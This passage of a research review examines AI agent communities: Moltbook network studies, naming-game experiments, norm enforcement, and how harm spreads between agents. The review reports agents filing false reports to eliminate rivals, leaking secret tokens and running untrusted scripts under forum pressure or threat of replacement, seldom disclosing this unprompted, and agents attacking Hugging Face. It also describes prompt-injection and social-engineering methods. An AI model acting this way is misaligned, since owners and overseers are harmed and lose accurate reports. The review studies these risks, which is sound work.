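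The other two studies have similar results, and the nested replies that Zerhoudi's team missed may account for part of the remaining gap. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026; not the Li who studied posting times) used an even earlier snapshot, taken about five days after launch. It also found low reciprocity, even though it counted replies to comments as well as comments on posts. The average post had five comments and the median post two, while one post had 20,209.

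Comparisons with people need more care than they usually get. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite reciprocity of 30–60% for human online communities and 22% for Twitter. The Twitter figure is a poor match for comments exchanged within a few weeks because it measures who follows whom, and following someone back takes one click and lasts for years. The gap between the agents and the 30–60% range is still too large to explain easily by differences in counting.

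The studies seem to disagree most sharply about thread depth, but they measured different sets of threads. Zerhoudi and his co-authors included every thread with at least one comment, half of which had only one or two commenters, and found that 85.6% were flat, meaning that no comment received a reply. De Marzo and colleagues included only threads with 25 to 99 comments. In their data to October, 13.2% of these threads were flat and the median depth was 3.

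Thread size can explain most of the gap between the published figures, even if agents behaved identically in both samples. In Zhang's data, about 11% of comments answered another comment. If every comment after the first had an 11% chance of doing so, 89% of two-comment threads would be flat, meaning that no comment answered another, but only about 6% of 25-comment threads would be.

Larger discussions had only slightly longer chains of replies. De Marzo and his co-authors found that width grew with the number of comments to the power 1.1 and depth to the power 0.1, so a thread with four times as many comments was about 4.6 times as wide but only 15% deeper. Their analysis may have missed long exchanges because it leaves out threads of 100 comments or more, which make up 0.49% of posts but hold about 62% of comments. Zerhoudi's team collected several thousand of the busiest threads in full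 and found one that reached a depth of 47, so the site has no fixed limit near the maximum of 4 that Zhang's team reported. But only about 0.5% of all threads reached a depth of 3.

A fast reply can also come from an agent that has read the post, because a language model can read and compose in seconds. The median wait for a first comment was 16 seconds in Zhang's data and 55 seconds in Zerhoudi's. Zerhoudi and his co-authors argue that such times are incompatible with reading and composing, which is true only of people, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. Fast first comments don't require any agent to watch the feed constantly, either. If 10,000 agents each visit every four hours at random moments, one arrives every 1.4 seconds on average.

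### A network that depends on a few accounts

Agents can influence each other without replying to each other. If A answers B, B answers C and C answers A, reciprocity is zero, yet each agent can affect the other two through the loop. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, looked for such indirect connections among 39,924 Moltbook users and 1.54 million comments.

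If one ignores the direction of the arrows, 99.9% of the users belong to a single connected network, but only 33.5% can all reach one another by following the arrows. The larger figure doesn't support the inference by Sodano and his co-authors that information can spread across the whole site, because it would be just as high if every arrow pointed at one user who never answered. The 33.5% is more informative, and it's higher than the reciprocity figures might suggest. But it still only describes possible routes, since a comment made in January and another made in February can form a route even if no information passed along it.

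The connections depend on a small minority of users. Sodano and colleagues deleted users from the recorded network and measured how much of its largest connected piece remained. Deleting a random 20% of users left 78% of it. Deleting the 20% who had commented on the largest number of distinct agents left only 15%, and deleting the 20% who had received comments from the most agents left 49%.

They take this as a sign that societies of agents may become centralised and fragile without anyone planning it. But one user in their data wrote 120,969 comments, nearly 8% of the total, and bulk commenters link thousands of otherwise unconnected agents, so part of the backbone they found is probably a few scripts. Testing for influence also requires knowing how the other agents would have behaved without a user, which deleting that user from a finished record can't show.

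Attention was even more concentrated than commenting. Price and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes, compared with 0.601 for posts, and the top 1% of accounts held 97% of the upvotes. None of the 20 agents that ranked highest for giving comments were among the 20 that ranked highest for receiving them. The agent that wrote about trust, eudaemon_0, was an exception to the general split. It commented on 401 agents and received comments from 423.

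The upvote figure is so high largely because scores were inflated in the first weeks. The top post in Price's data had 886,840 upvotes, but no post had more than 7,858 in Zerhoudi's data, which cover the same weeks and more. Moltbook had probably corrected the totals or removed the posts before Zerhoudi's data were collected. Without the 16 most upvoted accounts, the coefficient in Price's data falls to 0.837, which still means upvotes are very unequally distributed.

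### Human-like curves

De Marzo and colleagues found that several patterns in their Moltbook data match what earlier researchers had found on Reddit and Twitter. The number of comments per post is heavy-tailed, meaning that most posts receive few and a tiny number receive vastly more. On the curve they fitted to the busiest posts, those with at least 1,000 comments are about 17 times rarer than those with at least 100. The sizes of submolts are also heavy-tailed.

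Attention to a post also fades with age, much as it does on Twitter. The researchers measured the percentage growth in each post's comment total every half-hour, so a post that went from 20 comments to 25 grew by 25%. This growth fell in proportion to the post's age to the power −1.23, so at ten hours it was about a seventeenth of what it had been at one hour. Earlier work on Twitter found a decline close to the power −1.

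Upvotes were an exception to the pattern. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has roughly ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about 6.2 times as many (upvotes rise with the number of comments to the power 0.79). De Marzo and his co-authors tested whether downvotes, the poster's standing, votes arriving earlier than comments, or contentious topics could explain the difference, and rejected all four explanations.

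Zerhoudi's team attributes the scarcity of votes to the heartbeat checklist, which prompted agents to comment but mentioned upvoting only as general advice. This explanation is incomplete, because a uniform reluctance to vote would lower the totals in threads of every size and leave the exponent at 1. Repeat commenting may also contribute, since agents can vote only once on a post but may return to comment more often in large threads.

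Very simple processes produce the same statistical curves as a human community, so a group of agents with those curves isn't necessarily anything like a community. The best demonstration comes from a different group of agents. In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit some small German wikis from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments in which the tests ran. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the edits made under 1,201 usernames on those wikis.

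The wiki had no index, only a feed of the latest edits. In the researchers' model, an agent creates a new page 26% of the time, the rate they observed, and otherwise picks one of the last 100 lines in the feed at random and edits that page. The model doesn't include a page's topic or quality, yet its share of pages with many usernames was close to the wiki's. In the model, 8.4% of pages attracted at least ten usernames, compared with 9.7% on the wiki. For at least 40 usernames, the figures were 0.5% and 0.7%. Each edit lists the page in the feed again, which makes the next agent more likely to pick it, so a few pages grow very large through luck.

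A page's visibility in the feed mattered far more than its popularity in attracting newcomers. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, one with ten lines in the feed was about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as one with a single line. Having more past writers made little difference among equally visible pages once there were a few. These results fit poorly with the Moltbook paper, which cites the wiki study to support the idea that agents connect preferentially to popular content.

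Moltbook's feed works differently because it can rank posts by score, but it allows a similar loop in which visible posts collect votes and comments that keep them visible. The feed could also produce much of the fading. At 10,000 new posts a day, the newest hundred are replaced in about 14 minutes. Agents that wake on a timer and comment on whatever is near the top will soon stop commenting on older posts, even if they have no interests. Posts are replaced more slowly in small submolts, and a mix of fast and slow feeds could produce a gradual decline. This explanation is still a conjecture for Moltbook, but while it remains possible, the curves alone can't show that the agents form a society.

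### Helping without replying

The wiki agents were helping one another. Each was taking a timed test in which a question came back in varied forms over several rounds. An agent that had reached the fourth question wrote down the questions it had seen and the answers it had given, so that another agent on the same task, still at the second question, could prepare. Nobody had told them to cooperate. A username was typically active for about two hours, and most of the agents were never active at the same time.

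A study of reciprocity would probably have missed this cooperation, because the agent that left an answer had often gone by the time another could use it, and the agent that read it had no reason to reply. The pages lasted much longer than the agents, typically about fifteen days before a moderator deleted them, and carried the information from one set of agents to the next. The heavy tail would not have revealed the cooperation either, since the random model reproduces it without any. The cooperation is visible only in the content and purpose of the messages.

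Even this unusually full record is incomplete, because the server logs don't show which pages an agent read. De Marzo and colleagues could therefore establish that visible content predicted what agents wrote, but not how many agents passed the test because of a note. The record for Moltbook is less complete still. If an agent reads a post recommending a tool and installs it without ever commenting, it has responded to another agent, but the evidence is on its owner's computer, and the network studies didn't include data from there.

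## Do agent populations form norms and enforce them?

In a laboratory, unlike on Moltbook, researchers write every prompt, so they know what each agent has read. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether copies of a language model that meet only in pairs would all come to use the same name.

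### The naming game

In the standard version, the experimenters run 24 copies of one model and give them ten letters to use as names. At each step, the experimenters pick two copies at random, and each chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each copy's prompt lists its last five games, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt describes a two-player game and never mentions a wider group, and there is no reward for agreement across the whole group. The copies have no tools, so they are much simpler than the agents on Moltbook.

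An example with four copies of Llama 3.1 and two names, Q and M, shows how agreement spreads. With empty memories, a copy picks each name about half the time. Suppose A plays Q and B plays M, so each loses 50 points, while C and D both play M and each gains 100. The researchers found that after a mismatch, the model nearly always switches to its partner's name, so A next plays M with probability 0.951 and B plays Q with probability 0.995. After a match, it nearly always repeats its choice, so C and D each play M again with probability 0.990.

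Now A meets C, and B meets D. A and C match with probability 0.951 × 0.990 + 0.049 × 0.010, or about 0.94, and after that they will almost certainly keep playing M. B and D almost certainly fail to match, because B has just switched to Q. B has then failed with both names and goes back to M with probability 0.848. D has one success and one failure with M, and keeps it with probability 0.159. So three of the four copies will probably play M next, and D will soon meet one of them, although none of the copies was trying to get the whole group to agree.

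Copies of each of the four models in the experiment reached full agreement with one another. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by the fifteenth round, and the older Llama 2 took longer. If a round has as many pairings as there are copies, as in the team's later work, fifteen rounds is about 30 games per copy. Groups of 200 copies of Llama 3 also agreed, in about as many rounds.

This is a very simple form of coordination, since each copy changes its choice according to what its partners do. But when the researchers offered the whole alphabet, groups of Llama 3 settled on A, which single copies already chose far more often than any other letter. That result is closer to correlated behaviour, because copies that favour the same letter can agree without adjusting to one another.

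### A bias that appears only with memory

Flint Ashery and colleagues found no preference between Q and M in single copies of Llama 3.1 with empty memories, yet all 40 groups of copies settled on M. They call this a collective bias.

Llama 3.1 starts with no preference between the names M and Q, and its bias towards M comes from how it responds to earlier games. A copy that has failed with M and then with Q goes back to M with probability 0.848, while one that has failed with Q and then with M goes back to Q with probability 0.451. By the third game, copies choose M 56% of the time, and each match on M makes the next one more likely.

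The bias is therefore absent only from copies with blank memories. Anyone could find it in a single copy by showing it these histories one at a time. So checking a model's first answer isn't enough for safety testing, but this doesn't mean that groups have properties nobody could predict from their members.

A follow-up by the same researchers did predict them in this way. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how four models, including GPT-4o, respond to every possible memory, and then simulated groups of many sizes. They used eleven pairs of socially loaded words. A single copy of Llama 3.1 prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single copies of all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but groups settled on "her" for two of the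 models and "his" for the other two.

They describe very large groups with an equation:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i ends up in state k after playing one in state j. The first term counts agents that leave state k when they play, and the double sum counts those that arrive. The equation has no random term, so a given starting point always leads to the same result. In the simulations, chance determined the outcome in small groups, but above a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

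Agents on real platforms run on different models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games played by mixed groups of models from seven families, in which the stronger model's convention took over. It attributes this to larger models sticking more firmly to whatever makes up most of their memory.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and her co-authors also started groups in full agreement on one name and added agents that always played the other. They looked for the smallest number of these committed agents that could convert everyone else.

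| Model | Single copies choosing M, no memory | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

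In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the group's norm. Claude's figure of 21% is close to that, but the other models' figures range from zero to two-thirds. The figure is zero for Llama 3.1 because its groups abandoned Q without outside pressure. The Llama 3 figures are less certain than the rest because each comes from only three runs, and the agents had a shorter memory. Claude's collective bias is also uncertain, since 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

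Each agent in the game is equally likely to be picked, so a quarter of the agents account for a quarter of all encounters. On Moltbook, however, four accounts wrote roughly 30% of the early comments. If other agents read those comments, a handful of accounts could have the influence of a large minority. An operator could also program the accounts never to change their positions. *Indirect tipping* (2026), which extends the committed-minority experiment, calls this kind of pressure a "social attack surface".

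### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the agreement in the original experiment may not have been spontaneous. Language models are trained on the scientific literature on coordination games, so they might be reproducing its results. Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the game's rules, ten times each, and asked whether the setup was familiar. Most models correctly identified the setup as a coordination game and the best move after a match as repeating the same name. Fewer could predict how the whole game would end. The researchers also objected that the simulation's code has each agent keep the name it most recently matched on, which makes agreement in later games more likely.

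Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models had misidentified the game. When asked, every model they tested described a game with a single partner. The textbook strategy for that game is to keep the first name that works. If the copies had followed it, different pairs would have settled on different names and the group would never have agreed. The measured probabilities support the reply, since a copy of Llama 3.1 usually switches names after one success followed by one failure. Flint Ashery and colleagues also point out that a model reciting a known ending shouldn't switch to a committed minority's name.

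The critics are right that knowing about coordination could help the copies coordinate. This is a serious problem for anyone using models as stand-ins for people, but less of one for predicting what AI agents will do, since agents that coordinate because they have read about it are still coordinating. However, they may coordinate only when the situation looks like the textbook game, with a payoff rule and a numbered history, and a forum thread looks nothing like that.

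Independent tests confirm the main result but complicate the explanation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve open models through several classic experiments, including a naming game with 24 agents and ten names. Conventions formed easily, but at first all the agents saw the names in the same order and shared a preference among them, so they agreed without negotiating. When each agent got its own shuffled list, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and the eighth no longer reached it reliably.

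The original experiment had shuffled the list for every player in every game, so this shortcut can't explain its results. But in Bin Tareaf's study, presenting the character description as a table instead of a sentence was enough to stop one model from forming conventions. Bin Tareaf rates the finding that conventions form as robust and everything else in the study, including the finding that minorities can overturn them, as exploratory.

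### From conventions to norms on Moltbook

A norm is a rule that members of a group follow and enforce by correcting or punishing members who break it. The naming game has no norms in this sense, because both players automatically lose 50 points after a mismatch and no third agent ever steps in. Two studies, however, report finding such enforcement on Moltbook.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents and about a million posts from 27 January to 28 February. To look for norms, they used software to group posts by meaning within each of the 189 communities that had at least 100 posts. A language model then assessed whether the ten most typical posts in each group reflected a clear norm. It classified 406 of the 861 groups as reflecting one, and 130 of the 189 communities had at least one such group.

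This method detects recurring kinds of post, but posts can resemble one another for many reasons. A community for introductions, for example, will be full of introductions because of its topic. Feng and colleagues checked the judge against posts about mbc-20, a token-trading scheme in which agents post short commands in a fixed format. The judge described these groups of posts correctly, but scripts can post such commands in bulk, and the check doesn't show that any agent treated the pattern as binding.

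Their evidence of enforcement came from the same scheme. Its commands made up 57% of all posts in the dataset, and 356,389 of them appeared on 9 February alone. They spread into 47 of the 160 communities unrelated to trading. The researchers searched all 160 for posts discussing the flood and found 886, of which 305 were complaints. One agent objected that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam".

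The team reports complaints in 70% of the affected communities that discussed the scheme and in 50% of the unaffected ones that did. However, 17 affected communities never discussed it. Across all communities, complaints appeared in 21 of 47 affected ones (45%) and 30 of 113 unaffected ones (27%). This difference suggests that agents were reacting to what they saw in their own communities, although larger communities probably attract more spam and more complaints.

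It is harder to call the complaints enforcement. They were separate posts about the spam, and the study doesn't show that they penalised the spammers or reduced their activity. There were only 305 complaints, compared with nearly 600,000 commands.

Feng's team also reports that agents respond to social rewards, which matters here because a group can teach its rules through approval. The team calculated what share of an agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share was around 60% for the highest-scoring agents and around 35% for those in the middle of the ranking. It would be about 50% if upvotes had no effect and the most upvoted post came at a random point in an agent's history. Only the top agents fit the claim, and inflated vote totals in Moltbook's first weeks could also explain their result. The inflation made a long-lived agent's most upvoted post likely to be an early one,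 with most of its posts still to come.

They also found that 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts less like their own profile descriptions after their most upvoted post. But agents' activity drifted away from their profiles over time anyway. The token commands posted on a single day, which resemble no agent's profile, also made up about a third of the month's posts. A comparison with similar agents that never had a popular post would show whether the votes contributed to the change.

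### Warnings about risky instructions

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked at a kind of rule that matters more for safety. They studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments to see whether agents warn one another about instructions that could be dangerous to follow.

The study counted a post as action-inducing if it contained a word or phrase from a list that included "run", "execute", "should" and "how to". Of all posts, 7,173 (18.4%) met this test. Taken literally, the rule would include a post that says "people should be kinder", so the figure measures directive language, not dangerous instructions. The study classed a comment as norm enforcement if it contained words such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". Such comments were more common under action-inducing posts than under other posts, while endorsements were slightly less common.

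Manik and Wang call the difference significant, but they report no statistical test in their results section. There was only about one comment for every seven posts, so most instructions drew no warning. The word lists may also create part of the pattern. Posts that tell readers to run something are often about software and security, and comments on those subjects contain words like "unsafe" more often, whether or not the comments are warnings. As Manik and Wang acknowledge, they couldn't see whether any agent followed an instruction, so they couldn't tell whether a warning stopped an agent from following one.

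### Telling a norm from a habit

Even a genuine warning may come from an agent's training or its owner's instructions rather than a group norm. Developers train language models to caution people about risky actions, and a model that would warn a human user about a suspicious command will probably warn another agent too. In one rule file for a Moltbook agent, Wilson and colleagues told it to treat all interactions with other agents with caution and not to follow instructions in their posts. An agent with that file would be careful even in a community where no other agent was.

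The easiest way to check is to show the same posts to a fresh copy of the same model, away from the forum, and ask it to reply. If it warns as often as the agents on Moltbook do, a shared rule isn't needed to explain the warnings. Neither study made this comparison.

Observing newcomers is a better test, especially if the rule is arbitrary. Suppose the agents in one community end every post with the name of their model, although no instruction file or community description requires it. If a newcomer starts doing the same after a few visits, and stops when it moves to another community, it has learned a local practice. The practice becomes a norm if members also correct those who leave the name out. In MoltNet's data, 85.6% of the agents were active in only one community, so they can't provide this evidence. Differences between communities may reflect differences between the agents that joined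 them.

Another approach is to compare communities whose agents run the same model with the same instructions. If the communities follow different rules, their histories must have made the difference. In the naming game, for example, 26 of the 40 groups of Claude settled on M and 14 on Q. But separate communities can also arrive at the same rule by interacting. All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 arrived at M this way, and in the follow-up simulations, large groups of one model reached the same result every time. Finding the same rule everywhere therefore doesn't prove that it came from training.

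Punishment is stronger evidence that agents enforce norms when the punisher gives something up. An agent that complains on Moltbook loses almost nothing and may even gain upvotes. Economists study punishment with a game in which four players each get 20 points a round and choose how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 points and the other three gain 1.2 in total. Players can then spend one point to deduct three from another player. An agent that punishes a player who contributed nothing, even in the last round, is giving up points to uphold a rule.

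Bin Tareaf included this game and a bargaining game in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other can reject it. Normally both players get nothing after a rejection, so people who reject a low offer give up points to punish it. In one version the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so turning down any lower offer was profitable. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold at 40, and three had no consistent threshold. This suggests that many models don't weigh what they lose by rejecting an offer, so if one of them gave something up to punish another agent, that would be weaker evidence of a norm than the same act by a person. Researchers would need to vary how much the agent loses by punishing and see whether its behaviour changes.

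### Norms can protect harmful conduct too

The process that brings a newcomer into line works the same way whatever the rule is, so it could make a careless agent more careful if the rest of the group checks code before running it, or a careful agent careless if the group doesn't. Norms can also help agents carry out a harmful project. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the working rules on the message board they used helped them do it.

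The naming game gives some idea of how hard it might be to undo a bad convention. If models favoured the harmful option, well-behaved agents might need to make up as much as two-thirds of the group to overturn it. A single bad agent among 48 might be enough to overturn a safe convention that models favoured less. However, these figures come from choices between two letters, and a model trained to avoid harm may resist a harmful convention much more strongly than it resists a letter it favours less.

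Enforcement can itself do harm. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that competed to sell products on social media, win users for a chatbot, or catch fish from a shared lake. The researchers wrote the rules into the prompts and let agents report one another for breaking them. Any report removed the accused agent at once. In one set of runs, half the agents were copies of a model fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code, material unrelated to these settings.

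These agents broke the rules more often than the others, and in the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports against competitors. Some wrote in their reasoning that a report would eliminate a rival. Well-behaved agents disappeared nearly as fast as badly behaved ones. At the lake, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offenders, because overfishing by others reduced its own catch. Judged by the number of reports, enforcement was active in all three settings, but it reliably removed rule-breakers only at the lake.

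Ye and Steinhardt got better results by tracking how reliable each agent's reports and conduct had been and increasing the penalties for repeated false reports. Their best system removed half as many good agents as the simple rule did, while removing bad agents at the same rate.

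## Can harm spread between agents that are not working together?

Harm can spread between agents that have no common aim. For example, an agent might read a recommendation for a tool on Moltbook and install it on its owner's computer. If the tool steals passwords, the owner is harmed even though the agent wasn't taking part in a plan. If the agent then recommends the tool to others, they may install it and expose their owners to the same theft.

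For harm to spread between agents through posts, an agent must read a post, act on it, and write something that leads other agents to do the same. An OpenClaw agent's heartbeat, tools and skill file support all three steps. Strangers' posts also enter the same conversation as the owner's instructions, and the model can treat a post as an instruction. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent takes it as an instruction. Social engineering persuades the agent instead, for example by offering it help or appealing to its freedom.

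The first post might come from an agent that switched off a security check to finish its own task and recommends doing the same, without meaning any harm.

### When a chain grows

Whether a chain grows depends on how many new cases each case produces on average. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections:

R = n × p

Each case leads on average to R = n × p new cases, where n is the number of agents that read a post and p is the chance that a reader both acts on it and passes it on. Suppose 40 agents read each post. If p is 1%, R is 0.4, so one case leads on average to 0.4 new cases, then 0.16, then 0.064, and the chain dies out after an average of about 1.7 cases, including the first. If p is 5%, R is 2, and the expected number of new cases doubles at each step, passing a thousand at the tenth. The threshold between dying out and growing is a p of 2.5%, where each case leads on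 average to one new case.

These are averages, and a chain can end early by luck. At 5%, there is a 13% chance that none of the first 40 readers passes the instruction on, and about a 19% chance that the chain eventually dies out. A growing chain also slows down once most of the agents it reaches have already seen the instruction, or moderators start deleting the posts.

An instruction can do a lot of damage without spreading. If 10,000 agents read one popular post and 20% of them obey it, the post has 2,000 victims, even if none of them passes it on and R is zero. Since p combines obeying an instruction with passing it on, calculating R also requires measuring how often the agents that obey pass the instruction on.

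The average number of readers is also a poor predictor of spread on a site where a few accounts get nearly all the attention. In a large forum where 99% of agents have five readers each and 1% have 3,505, the average would still be 40. With p at 5%, an ordinary agent would produce 0.25 new cases and a popular one about 175. If every agent is equally likely to be the next case, a chain that starts with an ordinary agent dies out more than 99% of the time, even though the average R is 2. With p at 1%, the average R of 0.4 looks safe, but a single post by a popular agent would produce about 35 new cases.

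Harm can also spread more easily if the agents with large audiences read a lot, because an agent that reads more is more likely to encounter a harmful post. On early Moltbook, the top commenters and the top receivers of comments were different accounts. If agents that comment more also read more, the accounts best placed to spread a harmful instruction were not the ones most likely to encounter it, though an exception such as eudaemon_0 could have done both.

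### How much hostile text agents met

Nobody has measured n or p on Moltbook, since the public data show neither. Researchers have instead counted hostile posts.

Zhang and colleagues used pattern matching to look for attacks and found 15,915 in nine days. They put this at about 4% of all content, though their own totals give 3.3%. The rate reached 20% on the second day. They classified 61.5% of the attacks as "API injection", 31.9% as social engineering and 3.7% as prompt injection. They conclude that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but these percentages measure how often people or agents on Moltbook attempted each kind of attack, not how often it worked.

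Zhang and his co-authors also report that attack posts got six times the engagement of normal posts, with an average score of 309.3 against 51.3. Two posts could account for the whole difference. If "normal" means every other post, the published averages imply about 5,600 attack posts with a combined score of roughly 1.7 million. The four highest-scoring posts on the site, which the paper classes as social engineering, total 2.8 million, so the attack average can't include all four. If it includes two of the three that scored above 700,000, the other attack posts averaged about 50, the same as normal posts. Votes were also inflated in those weeks.

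The gap in comments is smaller, at 8.0 per attack post against 3.8, but harder to dismiss. Even so, one post about the flaw in the voting system drew 9,941 comments, more than a fifth of the total these averages imply for attack posts.

Zhang and colleagues' closest measure of obedience is a count of replies to attacks, of which they class 4.9% as compliant, 7.5% as defensive and 17.0% as philosophical discussion. At eight comments per attack post, each post receives about 0.4 compliant replies. This figure is not an estimate of R, because an agent can write that it agrees and do nothing, or follow an instruction without replying. The researchers worry about the 17%, arguing that the training that makes agents thoughtful also makes them easier to attack with philosophy. However, an agent that debates an anti-human manifesto has not acted on it, and many people would discuss it too.

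Zhang and colleagues also describe a post that would have made a much better test. Its author hid an instruction in the page's code, asking any agent that read it to reply with a set word and its own username. Each reply would have identified an agent that followed an instruction its owner never saw. They don't report how many agents replied.

Their search for leaked secrets has a similar weakness, because a pattern search can't distinguish a working key from an example in a tutorial. The search produced 25,376 matches, of which 572, from 101 agents (about 0.4% of the total), resembled the keys that programs use to log in to online services. The 6,128 "system prompt" matches include mentions of SOUL.md, which is an ordinary topic of conversation on a forum for OpenClaw agents. One agent, EmpusaAI, produced 8,118 matches, nearly a third of all matches. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some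 operators were running tools to harvest credentials, but the matches only show what accounts published, and a tool that collects credentials doesn't need to publish anything.

Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam, of the Norwegian research institute Simula, built the archive that Zhang's team used. In a risk assessment four days after the launch, they rated the situation critical, according to Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*. They found that more than 2% of content consisted of manipulation attempts hidden in harmless-looking text. Zhang and colleagues found only 87 matches for hidden instructions, or about 0.02% of posts and comments. Some of this hundredfold gap may come from timing, since attacks were most common at the start, but most of it probably comes from different definitions.

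Gautam told Simula that agents "do what they are told". This may well be true, but a count of manipulative posts can't establish it. Riegler added that people had instructed the most prolific manipulators, including accounts named "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan", to behave that way.

The largest figure for hostile content comes from *When Agents Talk*, a study by the security firm 10a Labs that the essay *No Agent's Land* reprints with commentary. A language model labelled 18.28% of 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Over 90% of these were toxic or manipulative rather than malicious: they insulted someone or used pressure, false authority or urgency to steer readers. When people checked about 400 posts by hand, the manipulative label was the least reliable.

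Of all the posts, 3,378 (1.5%) were malicious. A cybersecurity specialist reviewed the posts that the model had flagged as malicious. The malicious posts included attempts to collect passwords and to get agents to install untrusted skills, run commands or send their traffic through a stranger's server. Many appeared in the same communities as normal advice on trading or automation, so an agent couldn't avoid them by staying out of a few bad communities. An agent that read 50 random posts would have had about an even chance of seeing at least one.

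*No Agent's Land* draws a much larger conclusion from this. It treats the agents as a population whose allegiance can be won, and in which power belongs to whoever determines which commands the agents accept as authoritative. That is a coherent description of what could happen, but the study it annotates records attempts to win the agents over and no case of an agent changing sides.

### How often agents comply

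Compliance is easier to measure in an experiment. In autumn 2026, AE Studio, an American technology company, tested it at an internal hackathon. According to HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, the testers asked coding agents to repair a faulty pricing service. They gave each agent a private access token and explicitly told it to keep the token secret. Each agent could also use a forum with 24 other AI agents, which offered to help with the bug if the tested agent posted its token and ran an installation script. The testers ran 181 trials using nine models.

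| Condition | Posted the token | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|
| Forum of 24 agents making demands | 15% | 24% |
| Ordinary help forum | 2% | 0% |
| Forum not mentioned to the agent (49 runs) | 3 runs (6%) | 5 runs (10%) |

In the runs where nobody mentioned the forum, 80% of agents still opened it and 59% signed up. When the testers told agents that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without the threat. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes this as a doubling, though the rate rose by a factor of about 1.8.

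Agents rarely mentioned what they had done unless someone asked. Of the 43 that shared the token, 8 volunteered this and all 43 admitted it when questioned. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 volunteered this and 109 admitted it when questioned. The 181 trials would give only about 27 and 43 such agents, so these totals must include other runs. The results suggest that an owner would learn much more by asking an agent afterwards than by waiting for it to report.

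The comparison with the ordinary forum is less informative than the percentages suggest, because the two forums seem to have differed in at least two ways, the crowd and the demand it made. An agent on an ordinary help forum has little reason to post its token if nobody asks for it. To find out whether 24 agents are more persuasive than one, AE Studio would need to test a forum where a single agent made the same demand. HeadTopics also doesn't report how many runs used the ordinary forum. If there were 50, 2% would be a single agent.

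The overall rates depend heavily on which models were tested. Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, said that most of the leaked secrets came from DeepSeek and GLM 5.3, two open-weight models that anyone can run. Content filters at Google and Anthropic cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials. If those 50 are among the 181, the other models posted the token about 21% of the time and ran the script about 33% of the time. A platform's risk would then depend more on which models its members use than on how agents behave in general.

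Fifty refusals in a row are also weaker reassurance than they seem. A model that complied 2.5% of the time would still refuse 50 times running in 28% of such tests. That rate is the threshold above which a chain can keep growing if each message has 40 readers and every agent that acts on the instruction also passes it on. Ruling it out with 95% confidence would take about 120 refusals in a row.

AE Studio's results also cover only the first half of p, the chance that a reader runs the script, and not the chance that it then passes the script on. If 24% of 40 readers run a script, that is 9.6 agents, and the chain grows if slightly more than one in ten of them passes it on. The published accounts don't cover whether any agent did. The 24% is probably too high for casual reading on Moltbook, because these agents were stuck on a task and the forum offered help. It could also be too low for a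 harmful request that looks more innocent than a demand for a secret.

Other work supports the general finding that social pressure works on agents. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a month of activity by thousands of agents on a platform modelled on Moltbook. Agents disclosed more private information over several rounds of conversation than in a single exchange, so testing a model by asking for a secret only once will miss some failures.

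In a live test by Shwartz, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, Discord accounts, files and the ability to run commands. Northeastern University reports that sustained emotional pressure led the agents to take unauthorised actions. Even without pressure, one agent that had declined to arrange a meeting for Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, gave him the other person's email address so that he could arrange it himself. The test is evidence that agents give way to pressure from people, but only indirect evidence that they would give way to one another.

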